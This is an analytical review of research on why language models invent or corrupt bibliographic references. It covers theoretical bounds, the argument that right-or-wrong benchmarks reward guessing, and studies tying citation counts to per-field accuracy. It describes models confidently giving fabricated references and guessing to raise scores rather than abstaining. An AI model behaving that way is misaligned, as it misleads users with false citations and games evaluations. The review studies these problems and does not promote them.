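At least 16% of the model's statements of this kind would be false. Kalai and Vempala also show that no general argument could raise the bound much above M. In this case, they describe a calibrated model that repeats facts from its training text 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random, so it hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

### Testing the bound with film records

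Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship on records that resemble references. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, taken from the film database IMDb. Their model chose each field based only on the field before it, as in the wetland example. They trained it on samples of 10,000 records, varied how often records repeated, and had it generate 10,000 new records each time. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%.

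The false records increased only half as fast as the one-off records. The bound allows for this because it subtracts miscalibration, which was also rising. A bigger difficulty is that the experiment changed more than repetition. To get few one-off records, Miao and Kearns let some records repeat very often, which probably also left fewer different films in the sample for the model to mix up. In the wetland example, three quarters of the output is wrong even though every record appears 25 times.

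They then trained four small, older language models on invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer biographies appeared only once in the training data. In one of these models, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. The repetition also made the model overconfident about some facts, and the bound permits less hallucination when calibration is worse. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition raised the hallucination rate, while early repetition lowered it by 8–10%.

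### Why references escape the bound

Kalai and Vempala do not think their theorem explains invented article titles, although they mention them in their first sentence. People publish papers to attract readers, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs and web pages and in several indexes. The main exception they can think of is a paper published within the last day or so. If almost every paper appears more than once in the training text, M is close to zero for references and the bound requires almost no hallucination. For such facts they see "no statistical reason that pretraining will lead to hallucination".

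*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim that its hallucination rate is close to the share of facts missing from its training text. A small number of very new papers might be enough to make some invented references unavoidable, but they could not account for fabrication rates as high as those Topaz and colleagues found unless papers are much rarer in training text than Kalai and Vempala suppose.

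Kalai and Vempala's argument concerns how often papers appear on the web, but a model learns only from the part of the web that its developer collected. Developers also remove duplicate text before training, as they note. A paper listed on five web pages may therefore appear in the training data once or not at all.

Obscure papers still affect the bound less than their number suggests, because M counts mentions rather than papers. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 citations: 80 to each of ten famous papers, three to each of fifty lesser ones, and one to each of fifty obscure ones. The obscure papers are 45% of the papers but receive only 5% of the citations, so M is 0.05. But a user who asks about a narrow topic may be asking mainly about the obscure papers. Kalai and Vempala's main theorem is about text that a model writes without a prompt, and they warn that hallucination may be more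 likely when prompts differ from the training text.

A common record can also have rare fields. Many citation styles leave out the DOI, and some leave out page numbers, so a title that appears thirty times may come with its DOI only once. Kalai and Vempala extend the theorem to several types of fact, each with its own value of M, though the types in their example are references and social media posts, not the fields of one reference. If the extension works for fields, it predicts many wrong DOIs but does not explain invented titles.

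Their own suggestion is that models have limited capacity. A model may have far more weights than there are articles, but those weights can hold only so many bits and also have to encode everything else the model learns. Kalai and colleagues repeated the suggestion in a broader form in 2026, writing that poor representations "could be to blame". They point out that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. The explanation is reasonable, but neither paper tests it on references.

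### From judging statements to writing them

The 2025 paper supplies a theorem that does cover frequently repeated facts. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a statement is true. They imagine a test in which half the items come from real text and the other half are false statements drawn at random. The language model acts as the judge. It accepts a statement if it would write that statement with a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. They prove that

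error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements / false statements) − δ

The last term, δ, is a mild measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in real text.

The wetland model shows how this works. It can write sixteen references, of which twelve are false, so it accepts a reference only if the probability is above 1/12. Each reference has a probability of 1/16, so the model rejects them all, including the four real ones. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the real half, which makes its error rate in judging 1/2. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The theorem then gives

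2 × 1/2 − 4/12 − 0 = 2/3

At least two thirds of what the model writes must be wrong, and the true figure is three quarters. The Kalai–Vempala bound gives a minimum error rate of zero here, because no record appears only once.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a judge can make. If the model accepts a false statement, it must write that statement with a probability above 1/F, at least twice the statement's share of the test. If it rejects real statements, as the wetland model does, calibration requires it to give the rejected group about as much probability as real text does. Each real statement in the group gets at most 1/F, so the few real ones can take up only a little of that probability, and the rest goes to false ones.

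The judging errors can come from facts that follow no pattern and have little support in the training text, such as the birthday of someone whose obituary appeared once. They can also come from a model that is badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of model that predicts the next word from only the last two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. The wetland model has the same weakness.

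This is a better starting point for references than the bound on one-off facts, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure the important quantity, which is how badly a model judges references in this sense. Even a low error rate in judging would not guarantee accurate writing, because a model could produce the same false reference half the time and that reference would still be only one item among millions in the test.

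### Whether invention is inevitable

Both theorems describe models that have only been pretrained. Further training to make a chatbot helpful usually worsens calibration. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bounds are therefore of little direct use for predicting how often a finished chatbot will invent references. Even for pretrained models, calibration over pieces of information is hard to measure because a model can word the same fact in many ways.

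Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that hallucinations are not inevitable. IIT Library cites the paper in its student guide, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, but describes them as inevitable. A program with a database of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though it would predict ordinary text poorly. A model can also have quite a low hallucination rate while still answering many questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that rate for an unreleased Google model on a benchmark of factual questions, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% correctly.

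The library guide also quotes a different view, that language models "are not designed to represent the world at all" and only produce convincing text. This is a fair description of pretraining, which rewards likely words without checking whether a cited paper exists. By itself, this view doesn't explain why a model gets one reference right and invents the next.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

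If a finished chatbot does not have to be calibrated, developers could in principle train it to abstain whenever it is unsure of a reference. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose a model must supply the DOI of a paper, and its best guess has a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for guessing is

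0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × L

Abstaining scores zero. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing scores 0.05 points on average, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing scores −0.90 on average, so the model should abstain. The table repeats the calculation for higher levels of confidence.

| Penalty for an error | Guess at 5% confidence | Guess at 60% confidence | Guess at 95% confidence | Abstain |
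|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.80 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 9 | −8.50 | −3.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

If a test designer wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1 − t) points. That is three points for a threshold of 75% and nine for 90%. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

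Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though its scale may still rank such an answer below a fair one that contains a hallucination. In the 2026 paper, they also compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong but had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

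They then tested a simple safeguard on four stronger models. Each model answered a question twice, gave the first answer if the two were consistent, and otherwise abstained. The next table shows the results when the question did not mention a scoring rule. The net score subtracts a point for each error.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score | Net score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
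| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

When the questions did state the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score, even with no penalty for errors. With no penalty, however, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so that gain comes from having a second attempt.

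The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but not that benchmarks cause chatbots to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala calls that work "entirely theoretical", and the 2026 experiment did not train any models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods by their benchmark scores. This is plausible, but the pressure to guess can evidently be overcome, since Claude Opus 4.8 often declined in the tests by Topaz and colleagues.

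Incentives also work only if a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. With penalties of three and nine points stated in the question, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about incentives but treats this overconfidence as a separate problem. A model that assigns a 95% probability to its invented DOI being right will give it even when the penalty for an error is nine points.

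Kalai and colleagues also concede that tests with stated penalties differ from ordinary use, because people who ask for references seldom say how confident the model should be. Some requests, like the GhostCite prompts, do not allow the model to abstain.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for papers that appear several times in the training text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes the Kalai–Vempala bound to mean that hallucinations come from the long tail of rare facts. If one-off facts were the only cause, fabrication would be common for papers the model had seen once or never and would drop sharply for papers it had seen a few times. If limited capacity and imperfect learning are causes, fabrication should decline more slowly and continue among papers the model has seen dozens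 of times. If models also mix up similar records, they should make errors even about very famous papers that share authors and title words, as in Niimi's example of the two Goodfellow papers.

Comparing models of different sizes provides another test. The Kalai–Vempala bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for a small model and a larger one if both are equally calibrated and learned from the same text. If capacity is the main problem, larger models should invent fewer references, and the improvement should be greatest for moderately well-known papers, which a small model encountered in training but did not retain.

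Some parts of a reference follow patterns and others are arbitrary, so models should get the journal right more often than the page numbers, and the start of a DOI more often than its end. Under every account of learning, models should also have trouble with papers published just before the training cutoff, because few other texts had mentioned them when the developer collected the data.

If the incentive argument is right, the same model asked about the same papers should fabricate less when the prompt allows fewer references, and more when the prompt insists on a fixed number that exceeds what the model knows. Web search should help when it finds suitable papers. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds none, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

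## Experiments on how often a work is cited

Several of these predictions depend on redundancy, the number of times a fact or a paper's record appears in the training text. Outside researchers can't inspect the training text of most commercial models, so they use a paper's citation count as a substitute. Each citation adds an entry to a reference list, and well-cited papers also appear in lecture notes, blog posts and online discussions.

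### Citation counts and repetition in training text

The idea that repetition matters comes from earlier work on other kinds of text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied memorization, which means storing a passage well enough to reproduce it nearly word for word. They found that memorization rises with the logarithm of the number of times a passage appears in training, so going from 10 appearances to 100 increases it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that a model's accuracy on a question correlates strongly with the number of training documents that mention the question's subject.

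Zhong and colleagues tested whether highly cited papers appear more often in training text. They took 6,048 papers, from uncited to very highly cited, and searched two large public collections of training text for each paper's title together with its first author's name. The average number of matches generally rose with the citation count. It was close to zero for papers with up to four citations and consistently higher for papers with more than 128. Google result counts also rose but were less reliable. For example, one uncited paper, "Is this tragic or comic", produced 49.3 million results because other pages use the same words.

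The counts near zero may also conflict with Kalai and Vempala's assumption that even an uncited paper appears several times on the web. Zhong and colleagues drew their sample from a set of 1.92 million papers, 44% of which have four citations or fewer. Many of these papers may appear once or never in a commercial model's training text, if they are as rare there as in the public collections. The true counts are probably somewhat higher, since the search missed titles with different capitals or punctuation.

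### One hundred references from GPT-4.1

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used citation counts to study references written by a model, and extended the analysis in 2026. The reference that mixed up Goodfellow's two papers comes from this experiment. Niimi chose 20 topics in computer science, such as diffusion models and vision transformers, and asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each, in a fixed data format without explanations. The model could leave a field blank if unsure. Niimi then looked up every reference in Google Scholar, mainly by title, and noted its citation count as of October 2025. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 were corrupted and 17 were fabricated.

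For the real papers, Niimi also measured how closely each generated reference resembled the true one. A program turned both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared the lists; a score of 1 meant a perfect match. A correct reference to the Swin Transformer paper scored 0.995. A reference to the "Mega" paper scored 0.798, although its co-authors were invented and its venue and page numbers were wrong.

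Similarity rose with citations, with a correlation of 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that all the points lie on a straight line. The fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Niimi calls this relationship log-linear, because each tenfold increase in citations adds the same amount, about 0.20, to the expected similarity. The line accounts for 56% of the variation between references.

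The calculation covers 81 papers, although the scores imply that 83 references were to real papers. Niimi doesn't explain the difference. Two papers may have been dropped because they had no citations, and zero has no logarithm. Including two more papers could hardly remove so strong a correlation. But the calculation also leaves out every fabricated reference, because there is no true record to compare it with. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4.1 corrupts references to little-cited papers more badly, but not direct evidence of how often it fabricates references.

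The similarity score is also a loose measure of accuracy. The Goodfellow reference scored 0.914, although no paper has its title. The reference to the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation had the exact title but scored only 0.816, because GPT-4.1 gave the wrong venue, year and page numbers. A reader could find the intended paper far more easily from the second reference than from the first.

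### The two thresholds

Niimi derives two thresholds from the same data. The lower one, at about 90 citations, is supposed to mark the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from composing references to recalling them. To find it, Niimi rescaled the similarities so that the worst reference scored 0 and the best scored 1, and then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve:

rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + exp(2.360 − 0.523 × ln(citations)))

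Such a curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it crosses one half. Here, ln(citations) at that point is 2.360/0.523, or 4.51, which corresponds to about 90 citations. The 2025 version has the same curve but rounds this number to roughly 100.

The upper threshold, 1,248 citations, is supposed to mark saturation, the point beyond which GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost word for word. Niimi took this threshold from the plot instead of calculating it from the curve. Many similarity values cluster near 1 once ln(citations) reaches about 7, or 1,100 citations, and the least-cited paper in that cluster had 1,248. The table gives the values that the two fitted formulas predict.

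| Citations | Similarity on the straight line | Rescaled similarity on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 90 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1,248 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Neither formula shows a sudden change. Every logistic curve has an inflection point, so finding one is not evidence that the model starts to work differently there. Its position also depends on the rescaling, which depends on the single worst reference in the sample. At 1,248 citations, both formulas predict a reference that is well short of fully accurate.

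Niimi's examples include errors well above the saturation point of 1,248 citations. GPT-4.1 credited the Switch Transformers paper, which had 3,143 citations, to a group that included only one of its three authors. Other examples are the retrieval-augmented generation paper, with 12,218 citations, and Goodfellow's 2020 article, with even more. Niimi treats these cases as exceptions, caused either by interference between similar papers or by the model learning some details later than titles. With so many exceptions, 1,248 is better read as the lowest citation count at which this sample happened to contain a nearly perfect reference from the top cluster.

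Niimi also points out that the results become more consistent as citations rise. The variance around the line was about a third as large for the most-cited third of the papers as for the least-cited third. This is consistent with saturation, but similarity can't exceed 1, so scores near that limit would vary somewhat less anyway.

### Where the fabricated references went

In the first analysis in the 2025 version, which doesn't use similarity, Niimi split the references at the median of 818 citations and gave two points for a correct reference, one for a corrupted one and none for a fabricated one. The high-citation group averaged 1.245 points and the low-citation group 0.725. The revised version describes this difference as a large effect.

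A fabricated work has no citations, so it is unclear how one was assigned to either group. Niimi reports the test as t(98), where 98 is the number of references minus two, so the comparison must include all 100. The averages fit a split of 49 references with 61 points in the high-citation group and 51 references with 37 points in the low-citation group. At least 14 of those 51 must have scored zero, so at least 14 of the 17 fabricated references were in the low-citation group.

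The simplest explanation is that Niimi gave fabricated works a citation count of zero, which would automatically put all 17 in the low group. Without them, that group would have 34 real papers with 37 points, an average of 1.09, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 0.52 points to 0.16. GPT-4.1 would have got 12 of the 49 high-citation references completely right, compared with 3 of the 34 real low-citation ones. If three of the fabricated references were in the high group instead, the gap between the real papers would be 0.33, still much smaller than the published 0.52.

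The comparison can't show that GPT-4.1 fabricates more when citing little-known papers, because nobody knows which real paper, if any, a fabricated reference corresponds to. The correlation of 0.75 doesn't have this problem and is the better evidence in the study.

### Papers chosen by the researchers

Another limitation is that GPT-4.1 chose which papers to name. Smith and colleagues, who also let models choose, warn that easy and well-known references may be over-represented in such samples. The few obscure papers a model names may be ones it reproduces unusually accurately, which would make its recall of obscure papers look better than it is. Its recall could also look worse than it is, because an invented title can match the title of an obscure real paper, and the reference would then look like a bad attempt to recall that paper.

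Zhong and colleagues avoided both problems in their test of author names by choosing the papers themselves. They sorted papers from eight fields into 13 citation ranges, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096, and took up to 100 papers for each field and range. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The error rate for each paper is

error = (wrong names + missing names) / (correct names + wrong names + missing names)

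If a paper has three authors and the model gives three names, only one of which is right, then two of the five distinct names are wrong and two are missing, so the error is 4/5, or 80%. The average error was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. In all three models and all eight fields, the error fell as citations rose.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that models reproduce the details of famous papers more accurately. The models still made a fair number of mistakes about papers with thousands of citations, which should have appeared many times in the training text. Those mistakes support limited capacity or imperfect learning over an explanation that relies only on facts seen once. But every prompt supplied a real title and asked only for author names, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would invent a whole paper.

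### How often models name famous works

A model may also try to cite famous works more often than others, whether or not it remembers them better. The two effects are easy to confuse because researchers can look up citation counts only for real references. Suppose a model tries to cite 50 famous papers and 50 obscure ones, and gets 80% of the famous ones right but only 20% of the obscure ones. The real references then consist of 40 famous papers and 10 obscure ones, so 80% are famous even though the model tried to cite both kinds equally often.

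Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested the preference on a large scale in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of 10,000 published papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. They found about 43% of the generated references in a database of 134 million records. The share that exists is probably a little higher, because a manual check found that five of 58 supposedly nonexistent references were real.

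GPT-4o's real references had a higher median citation count than the papers' own references in every field. About 90% of GPT-4o's were among the most-cited 10% of works from their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the share for the papers' own references. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, a NAACL 2025 conference paper by the same research group, had already described this preference in models that suggested references for particular places in a paper's text.

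Algaba and colleagues made a stricter comparison to test whether the result came only from better recall of famous works. If GPT-4o produced 13 real references for a paper, they compared them with the 13 most-cited works in the paper's own list. If GPT-4o had tried to cite works as famous as those in the human list and only the most famous attempts had succeeded, the two groups would have been about equally well cited. GPT-4o's references were significantly better cited in 14 of 19 fields, which suggests that it names famous works more often than human authors do.

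The exceptions were history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine. Philosophy had only 15 papers in the sample, too few for a reliable test. Medicine was one of the largest fields, so the apparent preference there may come mostly from better recall.

Repetition in the training text explains only part of this preference. If GPT-4o named each paper as often as its training text cites it, its references would be about as well cited as those of human authors. The rest could come from the way the software picks tokens. If three papers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, software that always picks the most likely continuation will name the first every time. The task may also contribute, because authors cite narrow papers to support particular points in the text, and GPT-4o was given only the abstract. Of GPT-4o's real references, 28.7% overlapped between different papers in the sample.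 Only 8.8% were in the reference list of the paper whose abstract it was given, so it was rarely reproducing that list.

Models keep some citation preferences even when they don't need to remember any references. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes a test in which models were shown 30 papers and could cite at most 10. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but replaced the author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. The models still concentrated their citations on certain papers much more than random selection would, and experts in the field showed no comparable effect. Different models also tended to favour the same papers. A model could have recognised a famous paper from its title, so the test doesn't completely rule out the influence of memory.

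### Citation counts in Naser's audit

Naser also found that models cite well-known work. The confirmed references had a median citation count of 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, while Naser puts the medians for the four fields at 50 to 100. The table lists these results with the hallucination rates at the cut-off of 80, which include corrupted references.

| Model | References given | Hallucination rate (%) | Median citations | Open access (%) |
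|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4 | 1,036 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3 | 1,133 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9 | 668 | 85.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5 | 630 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3 | 743 | 77.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2 | 359 | 78.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3 | 731 | 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8 | 743 | 82.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4 | 675 | 83.9 |
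| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8 | 362 | 77.3 |

This is weaker evidence of a preference than the study by Algaba and colleagues, because Naser's prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" works. A person following those instructions would also name papers with far more citations than the median. Some of the references probably came from the lists that Naser supplied, so their citation counts would partly reflect Naser's choices. The comparison figure, a field median of 50 to 100 citations, is also uncertain. The median paper in Zhong and colleagues' much larger collection had only 7 citations, so the figure can't describe everything that researchers publish.

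The results suggest that a model can have a low hallucination rate by naming only a few famous papers, even if it reproduces references to obscure papers no more accurately than other models. The two GPT-5 models gave about half as many references as most of the others, and the works they named were the most cited. The other eight models show no clear pattern. For example, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 had similar median citation counts but very different hallucination rates.

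These preferences may not carry over to chatbots that search the web. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that users of Bing Chat, an early chatbot with web search, found references with fewer citations than before.

### Age, field and open access

Miao and Kearns varied how often their invented biographies appeared in training, but none of these studies did the same with papers, so some other property of famous papers could explain part of the results. Age is an obvious candidate, because an older paper has had more time to collect citations and to appear in training text. Zhong and colleagues used only papers published by 2019, before the training cutoffs of the models they tested, so their little-cited papers were not too new to have appeared in the training text. Algaba and colleagues ranked each work against others from the same field and year,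 and GPT-4o's real references had the same median year as the human authors' references, so age can't account for their main result.

Niimi's thresholds are more vulnerable to error because Niimi collected the citation counts 16 months after GPT-4.1's training cutoff of June 2024. A paper from 2023 may have received many of its citations after the cutoff, so its count would overstate how often it appeared in the training data.

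*LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of citations from that of other exposure. The study gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, and compared the scores with the papers' citation counts from May 2026. The correlation was weak, at 0.15. For the 2024 papers alone it was 0.19, although most of them had at most two citations when the models' training data ended. Citations made after that point can't have affected what the models learned. Shen and colleagues conclude that papers which later become well cited already attract more online discussion and sharing, and that models learn from this early exposure.

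The correlation for the 2023 papers was only 0.06, but with only 134 papers from 2024, the difference between the two years could easily be due to chance. The overall correlation is far below Niimi's 0.75. The two studies used different tasks, and choosing the right answer from a list is easier than writing a reference. The papers in this study also had at most 1,674 citations, while some of Niimi's had tens of thousands. Even so, the weak result suggests that citation counts may be a poor way to predict whether a model knows a particular recent paper.

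The same citation count can mean different things in different fields. In the collection assembled by Zhong and colleagues, biology papers averaged 45 citations and mathematics papers 25. A citation adds to redundancy only if the citing text is in the training data. Computer scientists often post free preprints, whereas structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals. A structural engineering paper with 1,000 citations may therefore appear less often in training text than a computer science paper with the same number. Niimi tested only computer science, so the thresholds of 90 and 1,248 citations can't be assumed to apply to other fields.

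Open access could also account for part of the preference for famous works. In Naser's audit, 77–92% of the confirmed references were to works that are free to read, compared with roughly 50–55% of the literature as a whole. Developers can collect free papers more easily, and a famous paper is probably more likely to have a free copy. Naser reports citation counts and open access separately, so to separate their effects, researchers would have to compare free and subscription papers with the same number of citations.

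## Field-by-field scoring: authors, titles, venues, years and DOIs

Citation counts help predict how accurately a model will reproduce a reference, but a single score for the whole reference doesn't show which fields are wrong. Researchers who score each field separately find large differences in accuracy between fields, though they disagree about which is the least reliable.

### Nine open models

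The largest test of this kind is *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, by Yuefei Chen and colleagues at Rutgers University. They chose 50 topics in computer science and asked nine open-weight models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each. They repeated every request in eight citation styles, which produced about 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in total. The models had no access to outside sources and entered the title, authors, venue, year and DOI of each reference in separate labelled fields.

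Chen and colleagues compared each field with a record in OpenAlex. If the reference did not match fully, GPT-5.4-mini searched the web for the work. The search was meant to catch real papers that OpenAlex doesn't list, and references to a preprint when OpenAlex holds the published version. Two experts reviewed 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them. They seem to have reviewed labels for whole references, so the labels for single fields may be more or less reliable.

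The table gives the percentage of references with each field correct in responses to prompts for 15 references. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights. The R1-Distill models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
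| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9.1 | 25.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, pretrained only | 10.3 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| Moonlight-16B | 6.2 | 20.4 | 31.2 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 2.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
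| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 10.2 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 2.2 |

Every model was least accurate on authors, getting them right in fewer than 14% of its references. Models were more accurate on venues, and more accurate still on titles and years, which scored about the same. Chen and colleagues write that this order holds for every model and every number of references, but R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B got the venue right more often than the title when asked for 10 or 15 references. The DOI's rank varied, from the best field for Qwen2.5-32B to the second worst for several other models.

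The fields also tend to be right together. If errors in Qwen2.5-32B's five fields were independent, the share of references with every field right would be

0.131 × 0.386 × 0.402 × 0.406 × 0.535 = 0.0044

or about 0.4%. The actual figure was 8.0%, some eighteen times higher. The model evidently retained nearly complete records of some papers and very little about others, which fits the results on citation counts.

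Citation style made little difference to the scores. The gap between any two styles was under 4 percentage points in every field. But the models filled in the same five labelled fields whichever style the prompt named, so this result might not hold when they write an ordinary reference list.

### What counts as right when the work does not exist

The percentages in the table include references to works that do not exist. An invented paper has no true year or DOI, so a checker can only compare the reference with the record of some other paper. When a reference has no DOI, Chen and colleagues' program uses the year to help choose that record, so the record will often have the year the model gave, even if it describes a different paper.

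R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B got the year right in 21.5% of its references but the title in only 10.9%, so at least 10.6% had the right year but the wrong title. Some of these may be real papers with garbled titles. In the others, the year is right by coincidence. If the papers on a topic were spread evenly over five years, an invented reference dated within those years would match the year of a randomly chosen paper a fifth of the time.

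In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) similarly warn that if their program could not verify a reference, an apparent error in the reference's details may only mean that the program compared it with the wrong paper.

DOIs are a bigger problem because Chen and colleagues' program looks them up first. Suppose a model invents a paper and gives it the DOI of a real one. OpenAlex returns the real paper, so the DOI matches but the title and authors do not. If the program scores the DOI against that record, a "correct" DOI only means that the DOI exists.

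This would explain why Qwen2.5-32B did better on DOIs than on titles. At least 13.3% of its references combined a correct DOI with a wrong title. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the model memorized an unusually large number of exact identifiers. That is hard to believe when the model got titles right less often, since a DOI in a reference list normally appears next to the title. The same procedure could also lower the scores for titles and authors. If a model describes a real paper correctly but adds another paper's DOI, all the other fields would appear wrong unless the web search caught the mistake.

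In computer science, a language model can easily invent working DOIs without having memorized any. Many of the field's papers are on the preprint server arXiv, whose DOIs consist of a fixed prefix, the year and month, and a serial number. The server assigns these numbers in order, so a model that has learned the pattern can use almost any number up to the month's total and match some paper.

### Which fields GPT-4.1 learns first

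Niimi largely avoided this problem by scoring the fields of real works only, using the 68 corrupted references among the 100 from GPT-4.1. The first author's surname and initials had to be right, any co-authors the model listed had to match, and the year, volume and pages had to match exactly. Niimi then compared the correctness of each field with the logarithm of the cited paper's citation count.

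| Field | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Venue | 0.37 |
| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

GPT-4.1 got more fields right for papers with more citations. Its accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily from fairly low citation counts. It nearly always got co-authors and venues wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, but began to improve above that level. Volumes and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers, and accuracy on years had no detectable link with citation count.

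Niimi's explanation is that some fields of a record are repeated more often than others. Lectures, blogs and discussions often mention a paper's title and first author, but the full author list, venue and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

The correlations do not measure how often GPT-4.1 got each field right. A field that it got right half the time for both obscure and famous papers would have a correlation of zero, so the result for years does not mean that the model usually got years wrong.

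The order is also distorted because Niimi left out the 15 completely correct references, so every reference in this analysis contains at least one error. When GPT-4.1 gave the correct title, authors and venue for a famous paper, the reference entered the analysis only if one of its numbers was wrong, which makes the numbers look less accurate for famous papers than they were. The excluded references were probably mostly to highly cited papers, and adding them back might reveal some link between citation counts and correct years.

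### Whole author lists and first authors

Chen and colleagues rank authors last, whereas Niimi lists first authors among the earliest fields a model learns. They probably disagree mostly because they define an author error differently. Chen and colleagues seem to score the author list as a whole, so one wrong co-author makes the field wrong. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each name right, independently of the others, it would get 33% of five-author lists and 11% of ten-author lists entirely right.

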